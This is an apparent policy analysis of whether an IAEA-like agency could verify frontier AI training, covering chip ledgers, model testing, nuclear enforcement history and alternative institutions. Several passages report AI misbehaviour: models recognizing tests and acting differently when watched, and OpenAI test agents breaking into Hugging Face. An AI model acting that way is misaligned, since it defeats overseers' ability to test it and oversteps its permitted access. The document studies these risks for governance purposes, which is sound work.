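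A state that splits the run can hide the buildings, but its purchases become harder to hide because it would need nearly 10,000 servers that were missing from the chip ledger, about 75 times as many as in the Taiwanese smuggling case. Supply records are therefore a better defence against dispersed training than satellites. If algorithms became nine times as efficient over two years, about 1,100 servers would be enough, and the ledger would have to be correspondingly more accurate. The treaty should also count the compute of a whole run across every site, because a limit on each data centre would encourage developers to use more of them.

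### Large runs without copies

Afina and Lewis wrote in 2023 that AI's intangible nature would make it "difficult, if not impossible, to contain", especially as open-source AI spread. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (October 2026), Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, considered an IAEA for AI unlikely and said that a comprehensive ban would be "practically impossible" to verify technically. He cited the secrecy of advanced work, the number of users, the mixture of civil and military uses, and the speed at which AI spreads into other systems.

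Afina, Lewis and Kozyulin are right that no inspectorate could find every copy of a finished model or watch everyone who used one. But most of Kozyulin's reasons are objections to policing how people use AI, which is a much larger task than checking who trains the biggest models. Nobody can carry out a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on a laptop. Secrecy is the exception, because it also helps conceal data centres. An agency could therefore leave copies alone and concentrate on large training runs, as Belfield and most other designers of such schemes intend.

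How much this would achieve depends on how soon comparable models become free to download. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

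Three months is very little time for an inspectorate. Operators at Thorp took eight months to notice that plutonium solution was leaking. If an AI agency took eight months to establish what a company had trained, an equally good model would probably be available for anyone to download before the agency reported.

Inspecting training would still be useful despite the short gap, because open-weight models also begin as large training runs in data centres. If China joined the treaty, inspectors could see the next Kimi model being trained just as they could see the next closed one. The decisive moment would then be the release of the weights, which companies announce publicly and nobody can reverse. To contain a dangerous ability, a treaty would need to let governments stop that release, a power the IAEA has never had over any export.

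Even without such a rule, the agency could warn governments that a more capable model was coming, giving them a few months to repair software or tighten other defences. The rule might also let the agency keep new abilities from spreading, but only those that no open-weight model already had. If governments slowed only the closed developers, open-weight models would soon catch up.

### Undeclared abilities in a declared model

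OpenAI also wanted its authority to test models against safety standards. Testers would then be looking for undeclared abilities, which the developer might have concealed or never noticed.

Rost argues that testing an AI model differs in kind from nuclear inspection. An inspector can count centrifuges or measure isotopes without being as capable as the people who built the plant. But someone testing an AI model has to set problems hard enough to reveal what it can do, and judge the answers. The UK's AI Security Institute has reported that leading models can complete cybersecurity tasks at the level of professionals with more than ten years' experience. Tests can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, and in research that Rost cites, they recognized tests with up to 80% accuracy. He thinks that even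 full access to the weights and training records would not solve this.

The contrast is somewhat overdrawn. Nuclear inspectors cannot prove that a country has no secret plant either, and in Iraq analysts overlooked a method they considered obsolete, so expertise matters there too. Some AI tests are also easy to score. If a model breaks into a practice network, the tester can see that it succeeded without knowing how to break in. Testers can also use other AI models if they have reason to trust them. But a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently, whereas plutonium gives the same reading whether or not it is being inspected.

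This is a serious problem for the compliance tests in OpenAI's proposal. It hardly affects a rule that developers must report large runs, because inspectors can measure compute without understanding the model. An agency that did test models could be as cautious as the IAEA is in its weaker annual finding. It could state which abilities it tested for, how hard it tried to bring them out and what it found, without declaring the model safe.

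## Plan for a violation: what follows when inspectors find one or are shut out

The IAEA can tell governments that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, but it can do very little to make the state stop. OpenAI's paragraph included no penalties, so anyone who wanted to add them would probably turn to the nuclear procedure. Commentators disagree about how well that procedure has worked, mostly because of two long cases, North Korea and Iran.

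### From the inspectors to the Security Council

In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009), Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, divides the procedure in Article XII of the agency's Statute into five steps.

1. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General.
2. The Director General passes the report to the Board of Governors.
3. The Board makes a formal finding of non-compliance.
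4. The Board calls on the state to put things right "forthwith".
5. The Board reports the matter to all members and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly.

According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, the Statute's repeated "shall" makes reporting noncompliance automatic in theory. In practice, the Board can decline to make a finding, and the Statute sets no deadline for reporting one to the Security Council. Goldschmidt thinks politics partly explains why the Board never reported South Korea for its undeclared experiments.

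The Board has 35 members and decides most questions by simple majority, so no single government can block a finding. The Security Council can impose sanctions or authorize force, but any of its five permanent members, which are also the five nuclear-weapon states, can veto either.

The agency's own penalties are mild and would not stop a state from enriching uranium. The Board can cut off aid and ask for the return of equipment and material supplied to the state. The General Conference, in which every member has a vote, can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds majority.

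A referral to the Security Council need not lead to punishment. Libya admitted in December 2003 that it had a secret weapons programme and agreed to give it up. The Board found it in non-compliance the following March, but reported it to the Council "for information purposes only". The United States began lifting sanctions in April, and by January 2008 Libya had a seat on the Council. An AI treaty could allow the same kind of referral to encourage governments to admit to an unreported training run.

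### North Korea, 1993 to 2006

After samples taken in 1992 contradicted North Korea's account of its plutonium, the IAEA asked in February 1993 to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. The IAEA's Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council. On 11 May the Council asked North Korea to reconsider leaving the treaty, but imposed no sanctions.

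North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty a day before it would have taken effect. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it froze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The agreement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty after all. The Board reported it to the Council again in February, and the Council did nothing. On 9 October 2006 North Korea tested a nuclear device, and five days later the Council imposed sanctions.

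Inspectors did their part well, catching North Korea's false declaration within months of their first visits. Diplomacy then kept the plutonium plants frozen for about eight years. But neither the agency nor the Council had an effective response when the country left the treaty. Von Hippel and Mousavian (2026), in *Taking a sledgehammer to the nuclear nonproliferation regime*, count North Korea as the only country to join the treaty and then defect to get the bomb.

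Goldschmidt wanted the Council to adopt a general rule before the next case. If a state gave notice of withdrawal after being found in non-compliance, the Council would treat this as a threat to international peace, and the state would have to surrender the material and equipment it had received under safeguards. The Council has not adopted such a rule.

An AI treaty would need a plan for violations even more than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does. If it also allowed withdrawal at three months' notice, a state could start a forbidden 90-day training run on the day it gave notice and be legally free of the treaty at about the time the run finished.

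### Iran, 2002 to 2026

The Iranian case has lasted much longer and is still open.

- **2002:** An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, recount.
- **November 2003:** The Director General sent the Board a damning report. The Board did not refer Iran to the Council, because Iran had just promised France, Germany and the United Kingdom that it would suspend enrichment and sign the Additional Protocol.
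- **September 2005:** The Board found Iran in non-compliance but left the timing of the referral open.
- **February 2006:** The Board reported Iran to the Council, which ordered it to halt enrichment in July and imposed the first sanctions in December.
- **July 2015:** Iran and six other countries agreed to limit its nuclear programme and admit more inspectors in return for an end to sanctions.
- **May 2018:** The United States withdrew from the deal and reimposed its own sanctions. Iran kept to the limits at first, then exceeded them step by step.
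- **12 June 2025:** The Board again found Iran in non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined in. Later that month Iran suspended cooperation with the agency.
- **September 2025:** Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how inspections should resume, IAEA (2025) records. By November, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites.
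- **28 February 2026:** Israel and the United States attacked again, starting a war in which further strikes hit nuclear sites. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors.
- **9 September 2026:** The Board reported Iran to the Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, explains that the finding of June 2025 had not been enough, and that a referral required a second resolution.

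Five days after that vote, Grossi told the IAEA's General Conference that its inspectors had done no field verification in Iran for over six months, apart from one visit to the Bushehr power plant in June (Anadolu Ajansı, *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*). The Council met on 27 October, but Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) called the referral largely symbolic because Russia and China could veto any sanctions. In mid-November inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites and had inspected only Bushehr that quarter (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

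ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) puts the missing stockpile at 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Von Hippel and Mousavian calculate that a single group of 175 advanced centrifuges could produce one bomb's worth of weapons material from it every 25 days. Iran has also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency is "increasingly concerned" about the plant.

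Iran's foreign ministry blamed the strikes for the alleged non-compliance, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The strikes cannot explain the finding of June 2025, which came before them. Von Hippel and the former Iranian nuclear negotiator Mousavian object that the 2025 finding mostly concerned activities before 2003, on which the agency had closed its inquiry in 2015. But inspectors found uranium traces at undeclared sites after 2015, so the Board had new questions to ask.

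The two authors also presume that Iran keeps inspectors away because it fears their reports could help its enemies choose targets. An AI agency would hold the locations and power supplies of the largest data centres, so its members might have the same fear. India and Pakistan have agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of them every year. An AI treaty could include a similar promise for declared data centres.

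### A way round the veto, used once

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal had an unusual provision that diplomats called snapback. If any participant complained of serious non-performance, the old UN sanctions would return automatically after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so the veto worked in favour of sanctions.

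France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the device in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China disputed the legality of this. The UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2025) lists the consequences, including a binding order for Iran to suspend all enrichment.

Snapback shows that a treaty can bypass the veto if the permanent members agree to it before they know who will break the rules. It is much weaker evidence that the penalty will work, because the restored sanctions did not bring inspectors back to the bombed sites.

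### Stronger inspectors, the same veto

Governments modelled the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) on the IAEA but gave it stronger rights of entry. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, a member can request a "challenge inspection" in another member's territory, and the inspection can begin at 12 hours' notice. No government requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

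*Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) describes how the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) dealt with two violators. In 2021 it suspended some of Syria's membership rights for using chemical weapons, but Russia blocked stronger measures in the UN Security Council. In 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine and imposed its own sanctions. The OPCW had not opened an official investigation when Wasil wrote that November. Russia had lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council in a 2023 election but remained a member of the organisation.

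Wider access would therefore not have solved the IAEA's enforcement problem. Both organisations depend on the Council for serious penalties, and in both cases a permanent member protected an ally or itself.

### Has the IAEA succeeded?

Watson took the harshest view in a 2023 commentary for the Hudson Institute, writing that "we're already doomed" if the alarmists are right about AI and governments respond with an IAEA-style solution.

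Wasil thinks that the IAEA and the OPCW give governments valuable information, but that enforcement depends on what the major powers want at the time. The Biological Weapons Convention supports his point about information. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme despite it until defectors exposed the work.

Brundage wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* during the bombing of Iran in 2025. He likes the idea of an AI agency and expects chips to be easier to monitor than nuclear supplies. But he observed that "bombs are still falling" even though hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran. Inspectors could measure enrichment but could not settle whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, and the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about that. He expects it to be similarly hard to tell whether an AI company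 has quietly switched off an important safety feature.

Even under a simple reporting rule, governments will want to know the intent behind a violation when they choose a response, since they would treat a clerical error very differently from a secret military project.

Afina and Lewis reject the IAEA as a model for AI, but in June 2023 they credited the agency with helping to reverse violations and prevent proliferation everywhere, "including thus far in Iran", except in North Korea. Their judgement about Iran looks worse now. Belfield modelled his own agency on the IAEA, so he evidently also thinks its record is worth building on.

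Praise for the IAEA and despair about it can both be justified because they concern different groups of states. Von Hippel and Mousavian report that treaty negotiators in the 1990s judged 44 countries technologically capable of making nuclear weapons. Nine countries have them today, leaving 35 that probably could have built a bomb but do not have one. Safeguards suit such countries because a government that can see its neighbour's reactors are peaceful has less reason to want a bomb. It is impossible to say how much inspectors contributed, since alliances and cost also held countries back.

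The despair comes from the few governments that resisted. Carlson lists six states that the Board has reported for non-compliance:

| State | First finding | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | UN inspectors dismantled the programme after Iraq had lost a war |
| Romania | 1992 | A new government had itself revealed its predecessor's experiments |
| North Korea | 1993 | It left the treaty and tested a bomb |
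| Libya | 2004 | It had already agreed to give up its programme |
| Iran | 2005 | Sanctions, a deal, the deal's collapse and two wars |
| Syria | 2011 | The Council did not act, and the agency settled its questions only after the government fell |

Grossi cited Syria as a success in September 2026, according to UN News' *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026). Patient inspection did succeed there, but the success came some fifteen years after the finding and depended on a new government's cooperation. A referral did not quickly force an unwilling government to comply in any of the six cases. Iran between 2006 and 2015 comes closest. Wasil credits sanctions with bringing Iran to negotiate, but this took nine years and required Russia and China to vote with the West.

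For AI, the countries that resisted matter more than the 35 that remained without nuclear weapons. This is because an agency monitoring the largest training runs would mostly inspect two rivals, the United States and China, and either could decide that winning was worth a violation.

### How fast governments respond

The table compares the pace of nuclear enforcement with a 90-day training run.

| Step | Dates | Time taken | Training runs that would fit |
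|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea: finding to first Council resolution | April–May 1993 | 40 days | 0.4 |
| Iran: damning report to finding | November 2003–September 2005 | 22 months | 7.6 |
| Iran: finding to referral | September 2005–February 2006 | 4 months | 1.5 |
| Iran: referral to first UN sanctions | February–December 2006 | 11 months | 3.6 |
| Iran: second finding to referral | June 2025–September 2026 | 15 months | 5.0 |
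| North Korea: first nuclear test to sanctions | October 2006 | 5 days | 0.1 |

The UN Security Council moved fast only once, after North Korea had already tested a nuclear bomb. Some of the delay over Iran was useful, because holding back in 2003 helped persuade Iran to suspend enrichment for a while. A treaty with strict deadlines would leave less room for such bargaining.

AI gives negotiators much less time. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that governments could respond to a violation before it succeeded. Nobody knows yet what the equivalent period for AI is, but Brundage thinks it could be months, and might be hours or even seconds for some important changes.

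The Board took 15 months after its second finding on Iran to refer the case to the Council, a pace that would be far too slow for AI. At the rate of algorithmic progress assumed in the chip calculation, a forbidden training run would need only about a quarter as many chips after 15 months. Open-weight models trail closed ones by about three months, so an ability that alarmed inspectors in a new closed model could also be free to download long before the Council met.

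Shutting out inspectors would also do more lasting damage to AI verification than to nuclear verification. If Iran readmits inspectors, they can weigh the uranium that remains and look for the rest. But chips that have spent a year on a secret project look the same afterwards, and inspectors cannot account for that computing time unless a trustworthy log survives.

### What to settle before the first violation

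A proposal should answer at least five questions in its founding text, because governments will not agree on the answers once one of them is accused.

1. **Who decides?** A majority of a board is a reasonable choice. Wasil and colleagues note that the IAEA reserves 13 Board seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology. An AI agency that copied this would give seats to the United States and China, so the treaty should take away a member's vote in its own case.
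2. **On what evidence?** An unreported run or an unjustified refusal of access should be enough. The treaty also has to say whether the board may rely on foreign intelligence that the accused government cannot see.
3. **How fast?** The deadline for restoring access should depend on the size of the site. A site with 100,000 H100 chips would need about 29 days for a run at the reporting threshold, but the largest sites would need only a few. If the board has not voted by a fixed date, the case should go to all members automatically.
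4. **With what penalty?** Goldschmidt proposed that a state in non-compliance that does not fully cooperate should have to suspend enrichment and reprocessing. The AI counterpart would be a halt to all training above the threshold in that country until inspectors had resolved the matter. As with snapback, the halt should begin automatically and require a vote to end.
5. **What if the violator is a permanent member of the Security Council?** The nuclear procedure offers almost nothing here, because the treaty exempts all five from its ban on nuclear weapons.

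The fifth question is the hardest, and it concerns the countries that matter most. Under the UN Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Security Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. The United States or China could therefore veto any Council penalty against itself.

Belfield's chip treaty would avoid the Council by leaving penalties to the countries that supply chips. But the United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so threatening to cut China off would add little. Penalising the United States would require Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to withhold chips and machinery from a country that most of them rely on for defence.

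Arms control between Washington and Moscow relied on each side's freedom to respond in kind. When Russia stopped New START inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year, the United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas. Both governments said they would keep to the warhead limits, but neither could check the other as before. An AI treaty could likewise let the United States or China exceed a limit that the other had broken. Neither would need a vote by other countries to do so, so a violator would have to take the threat seriously. But carrying it out would restart the race that the limit was meant to slow.

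## Choose what to copy and what to replace

Several critics would avoid the problems of inspection and punishment by starting from a different kind of institution. They mostly name the institutions they prefer without describing how they work, so a drafter has to determine what each one does and how much of OpenAI's list it would cover.

### What the critics would build

Afina and Lewis want an international AI agency that would gather evidence, help governments negotiate and carry out long-term research. Their model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. Hundreds of volunteer scientists assess published research for the IPCC, which does none of its own, and government delegates then approve each report's summary line by line. The process is slow, but a government that has approved the wording finds it awkward to dispute the findings later. A similar panel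 for AI could help meet Stewart's requirement that states first agree on the danger.

Climate scientists publish most of their data, but many of the important facts about frontier AI are held inside a few companies. Without a right to demand those facts, a panel on AI would have to rely on what the companies chose to release.

Afina and Lewis would also consider expanding the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. Its Radio Regulations, a binding treaty, divide the radio spectrum among users such as broadcasters, aircraft and satellites. Governments revise the treaty at a world conference every three to four years, and Afina and Lewis think regular revision would suit a fast-moving technology. The same procedure could update a compute threshold, but not often enough. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as the chip calculation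 assumed, developers would need only 1/27 as much compute for the same result after three years.

The ITU also has an easier task than an AI agency would. Most countries follow the radio plan without inspectors because they would likely suffer interference themselves if they ignored it, but an AI developer that ignores a limit may gain an advantage over everyone who obeys it.

Horowitz and Kahn add the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) to the list. ICAO writes safety standards, governments put them into national law, and national authorities license the pilots, aircraft and airlines. Governments must tell ICAO when they depart from a standard, and since 1999 ICAO has also audited how well they supervise their own aviation. Other governments can impose the main penalty, which is to refuse entry to airlines from countries with poor oversight. That threat works because international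 airlines have to land abroad. An AI developer with a large home market depends less on foreign customers, and a military project doesn't need any. ICAO's founding treaty also exempts military aircraft.

Both pairs of critics mention the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Before a company tries a new drug on people, it must show the FDA its laboratory results. Trials then grow from a few dozen volunteers to hundreds and usually thousands, and the FDA reviews the evidence before the drug goes on sale. The company has to show that the drug is safe and effective, so the regulator doesn't have to prove that it is dangerous. Afina and Lewis imagine AI products launched in similar stages, with audits and risk assessments.

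FDA-style approval is the only one of the critics' main models that would provide the power to restrict deployment, which OpenAI wanted and the IAEA lacks. But the FDA approves a drug for stated uses, and a general-purpose model has no list of uses to approve. The FDA is also a national agency whose power comes from controlling access to the American market. And the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during testing, so a regulator that first saw a model when its developer applied to release it would have missed them.

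Afina and Lewis also suggest a less familiar example, the European Union's reference laboratory for genetically modified food and feed. A company that wants to sell a modified crop in the EU must supply samples and a method for detecting it, and the laboratory checks that the method works. An AI regulator could likewise require developers to supply a way of recognizing their models. Investigators could then trace some stolen copies, although a thief might defeat the test by training the model further.

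Horowitz and Kahn also cite the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which sets out what states may do in which waters and provides tribunals for disputes. The United States has never joined it but follows most of its rules as customary international law. It might treat some AI rules the same way, but that would not give inspectors the right to enter an American data centre.

| Model | OpenAI's tasks it could help with | What it would leave undone |
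|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel (IPCC) | Supplying evidence for thresholds and tests | All inspection, auditing and restriction |
| Revisable treaty (ITU) | Setting thresholds and security standards | Checking that developers comply |
| Standards with audits of governments (ICAO) | Safety and security standards, and checks on national regulators | Direct inspection of developers, tracking of compute, military projects |
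| Product approval (FDA) | Safety tests, audits and limits on deployment | Secret training runs, and models used only inside a company or abroad |
| Rules of conduct (Law of the Sea) | Settling disputes over who may do what | Inspection, testing and tracking |

The strengths of these bodies are mostly in safety standards, security and deployment, where the IAEA is a poor precedent. None of them would track the world's compute, look for hidden data centres or limit how fast AI improves. They would work better as additions to an IAEA-like agency than as replacements for one, which is how the critics present them.

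Horowitz and Kahn would rather upgrade the institutions that already oversee consumer products, bank loans and weapons testing. Their argument is persuasive for harms that arise from a particular use, because a banking regulator can recognize an unfair loan whatever software approved it. But no sector's regulator is clearly responsible for a model that escapes its test environment, or for a training run whose developer has not yet decided what to sell.

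### How far the UN has got

The UN already has a version of the scientific panel. Member states agreed on the idea in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, and in August 2025 the General Assembly set up a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarizes existing research each year but does not prescribe policy. Neither body covers military AI.

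In June 2026 the panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", according to *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, a page from the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC). It also said that the technology was outpacing scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt. Three years earlier, Afina and Lewis had found no hard evidence of a catastrophic risk. The panel, which is the kind of body they recommended, considers catastrophic harm possible but has not said how likely it is.

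The first Global Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that in November Guterres was still asking countries to develop a framework that would be globally inclusive and keep humanity in control of the technology. By late 2026, the UN had a panel that writes reports and a forum where governments talk, but neither could demand a company's records or enter a data centre.

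The United States objects to much more than inspectors. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a UN meeting that the United States would "totally reject" any attempt to give international organizations central control of AI, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. A panel that only summarizes research can go ahead despite this opposition, but an ITU or ICAO for AI would have much the same trouble as an IAEA.

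The bodies will also lose their main sponsor when Guterres leaves office on 31 December. The head of the IAEA is one of the candidates to succeed him, and *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice of his successor critical.

### What the IAEA's head thinks

On 7 July 2026, the second day of the Global Dialogue, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti published an interview in which Rafael Grossi said he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance. He argued that the "algorithmic universe" was so complex that it was almost impossible to grasp what was happening in Russia, China and the United States. He asked how anyone could put all this into one bag and pretend to govern it.

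In the RIA Novosti interview, Grossi wanted a practical approach with some common criteria. He also thought it very important to work with the leading AI companies to get "certain minimum guarantees", just as the IAEA works with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation. He was optimistic about AI overall and said he would use it in office, but that a human must make the final decision.

The news agency's headline described Grossi as opposing "global control" of AI, a stronger position than the one in his quoted words. The Russian term for governance can also mean management or control, and Grossi probably gave the interview in another language. A drafter can cite his general scepticism but should not rely on the exact wording.

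Grossi objects to governing AI as a whole, but the IAEA has never governed nuclear technology as a whole. It checks a specific promise about nuclear material, which it can do without understanding everything that happens in a country's laboratories. His doubts are therefore compatible with a narrow agency that checks reports of large training runs. His "common criteria" could even include a shared reporting threshold, though he did not say what he meant by them or by the guarantees.

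The comparison with Rosatom needs care because Rosatom belongs to the Russian state, and the IAEA inspects in Russia under an agreement with the government. An AI company that gave Grossi's minimum guarantees with no law to enforce them could withdraw them whenever a competitor got ahead.

Grossi was also a candidate for UN secretary-general when he spoke, and in the same interview he promised to talk with everyone if elected. A winner needs nine votes in the Security Council and no veto. According to Al Jazeera's *Rafael Grossi is eyeing the UN’s top job* (2026), he came second to Costa Rica's Rebeca Grynspan in a November straw poll, with nine members encouraging him and four discouraging him. Analysts expected China and Russia to oppose him as too close to Washington. His doubts about AI governance were unlikely to hurt him with the Trump administration, but not every candidate shared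 them. According to Lrytas, his rival Ivonne A-Baki wanted AI regulated like nuclear weapons and warned that a third world war would also involve AI.

### Krawec's 24 tools

Krawec does not argue for or against an IAEA for AI. She observes that people usually reject the comparison at the level of whole organizations, without examining the tools that inspectors use. So she listed 24 tools with which the IAEA's safeguards department evaluates states, and looked for a counterpart to each in model development and in compute. She judged feasibility by four questions:

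- **Technical:** How complex would the tool be to put into practice?
- **Institutional:** Would it need several governments to cooperate, or could one party develop it alone?
- **Political:** Who would be interested, willing and able to do it?
- **Temporal:** Could it start within a year, or would it take many years or decades?

She discusses three tools in detail. Her public database of AI news, patents and chip shipments gets a high rating because independent researchers could build it alone. It would also need little labour once it was running, judging by the IAEA, where an analyst may spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting entries for their assigned countries.

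Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. States use the IAEA's scheme to report things their agreements do not require, such as some trade in uranium ore concentrate, or to report monthly or quarterly instead of once a year. AI developers already publish "system cards" that describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results. Krawec would like them to add known cases of misuse, outside audits and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. She expects some companies to agree in the hope of avoiding stricter laws.

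Hardware inventories get a low rating. A data centre would submit a confidential list of its chips, servers, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec finds the idea sound, but only a central body with legal powers could demand such lists, and none exists.

These ratings are more useful for deciding what to do next year than for designing an agency. Inventories rate low mainly because no agency exists, so citing that rating as evidence that an agency could not collect them would be circular. Krawec also gives no rule for combining the four answers into one rating, so another assessor might reach different results.

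Krawec's criteria leave out how much each tool would reveal. The database would be the easiest to build, but it would contain little about a secret training run. Voluntary reports are useful to the IAEA partly because they add to compulsory declarations that inspectors check. In AI, there would often be no such declarations. Krawec says that the IAEA's system works because analysts compare overlapping sources. If a company wrote both the press release in the database and the voluntary report, comparing the two would prove little.

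For the longer term, she proposes an international research programme on verification, perhaps within the Global Partnership on AI. This would cost less than founding a new treaty body. But the partnership once treated governance as off limits for its experts, so the programme would need a written mandate to study it.

### The lesson from chemical weapons

In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü argue that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Üzümcü led the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, from 2010 to 2018. Robinson had already called for binding global rules after the 2024 Seoul summit, in a statement published by The Elders, a group of former leaders she chaired at the time. She thought voluntary agreements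 between companies and a few countries were not enough.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Üzümcü once administered, weakens two of the objections to an AI agency, although success with other dangers does not show that AI can be governed in the same way. The convention applies the same rules to every member, including the five nuclear-weapon states. The United States and Russia declared the largest stockpiles, and both let OPCW inspectors verify that they had destroyed them. The inspectors also visit private chemical plants. A treaty can therefore open great powers and their companies to inspection under the same rules as other members, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not do.

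The convention also deals with substances with both peaceful and harmful uses. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and holds types and amounts that fit that purpose. Because intentions are hard to verify, it also lists chemicals of concern and requires plants to declare them above set quantities. An AI treaty could similarly combine a broad ban, for example on using AI to build biological weapons, with a requirement to declare large training runs.

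The parallel fails in an important way because neither the United States nor China wants to give up advanced AI, whereas Washington and Moscow had decided they could do without chemical weapons before they let inspectors watch them destroy their stocks. The convention is therefore better evidence that equal inspection can work than that the United States and China would accept it. The convention also does nothing about the Security Council veto, which has shielded violators of the chemical ban too.

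### Inspection without a treaty

Anthropic, a leading AI company, has already given outsiders access to some of its unpublished internal material. METR, an independent research group that evaluates AI models, used that access to review the company's risk reports.

OpenAI's idea of limiting how fast AI capability grows each year would require this kind of access, because someone would have to measure the growth inside the companies. Voluntary reports like those in Krawec's scheme would leave that measurement to the companies.

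Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, and the IAEA also protects commercial secrets. But readers of the published version cannot check the main conclusion. A treaty could require a full version for a few security-cleared officials from member states and a redacted one for the public. Each government would then have to trust other countries' officials with information that might speed up those countries' developers.

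Reviews that depend on a company's consent still fall far short of safeguards. The company can refuse the next review, and its competitors do not have to allow anything similar. Reviewing a risk report also does not show whether the company used its chips for undeclared work.

Governments could use national laws to make some outside inspection compulsory without waiting for a treaty. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026) proposes that governments require developers to register frontier models before deployment, report incidents by a legal deadline and admit independent auditors to their testing environments. August, a professional AI auditor, found that a university chatbot meant for general questions had been opening students' personal records. Engineers had fixed the fault but hadn't recorded it, because no rule required them to.

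August sees the same gap at the largest companies. She writes that OpenAI's teams had seen warning signs for weeks before outsiders learned that its test agents had broken into Hugging Face. The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems does not apply until December 2027, and it would not cover a near miss that harmed nobody. Her plan does not need international agreement, but it would miss the most important developers unless the United States and China adopted it.

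Neither pair of critics mentions that the IAEA offers a precedent for incident reports. Five months after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, IAEA member states adopted a convention that requires a government to notify others promptly of a nuclear accident that could affect them. All five nuclear-weapon states joined. Governments agreed so quickly partly because they had to share a warning, not open their plants. An AI version would suit the incidents of 2026 better than safeguards would, and it could come into force long before inspectors were ready to check chips.

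### What to copy, adapt or drop

The table applies to an agency that verifies reports of large training runs. National regulators would decide which products may go on sale, and an international body could audit those regulators the way ICAO audits aviation authorities.

| IAEA feature | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow promise that inspectors can check | Copy | Governments need not agree on every danger of AI, and inspectors need not judge every use |
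| Declarations by governments, with national laws that bind companies | Copy | This already works for private nuclear operators, if the national regulator is independent of them |
| The power to report that it cannot verify a state's declarations | Copy | A state gains less by shutting inspectors out |
| Comparison of declarations, inspections and open sources | Copy | Each source can expose errors in the others, and researchers can start the public database now |
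| Early notice of accidents | Copy, and add near misses | It suits the failures of 2026 and needs no inspectors |
| Material accountancy | Adapt | A ledger can count chips, but only workload checks can show what they did |
| Access to undeclared sites | Adapt | The IAEA's wider access is optional for states; an AI treaty should make it compulsory from the start |
| Exclusion of military activities | Adapt | Inspectors could check a military site's power supply and servers without reading any screens |
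| Technical assistance | Adapt | Benefits attract members, but inspectors need a separate department and budget |
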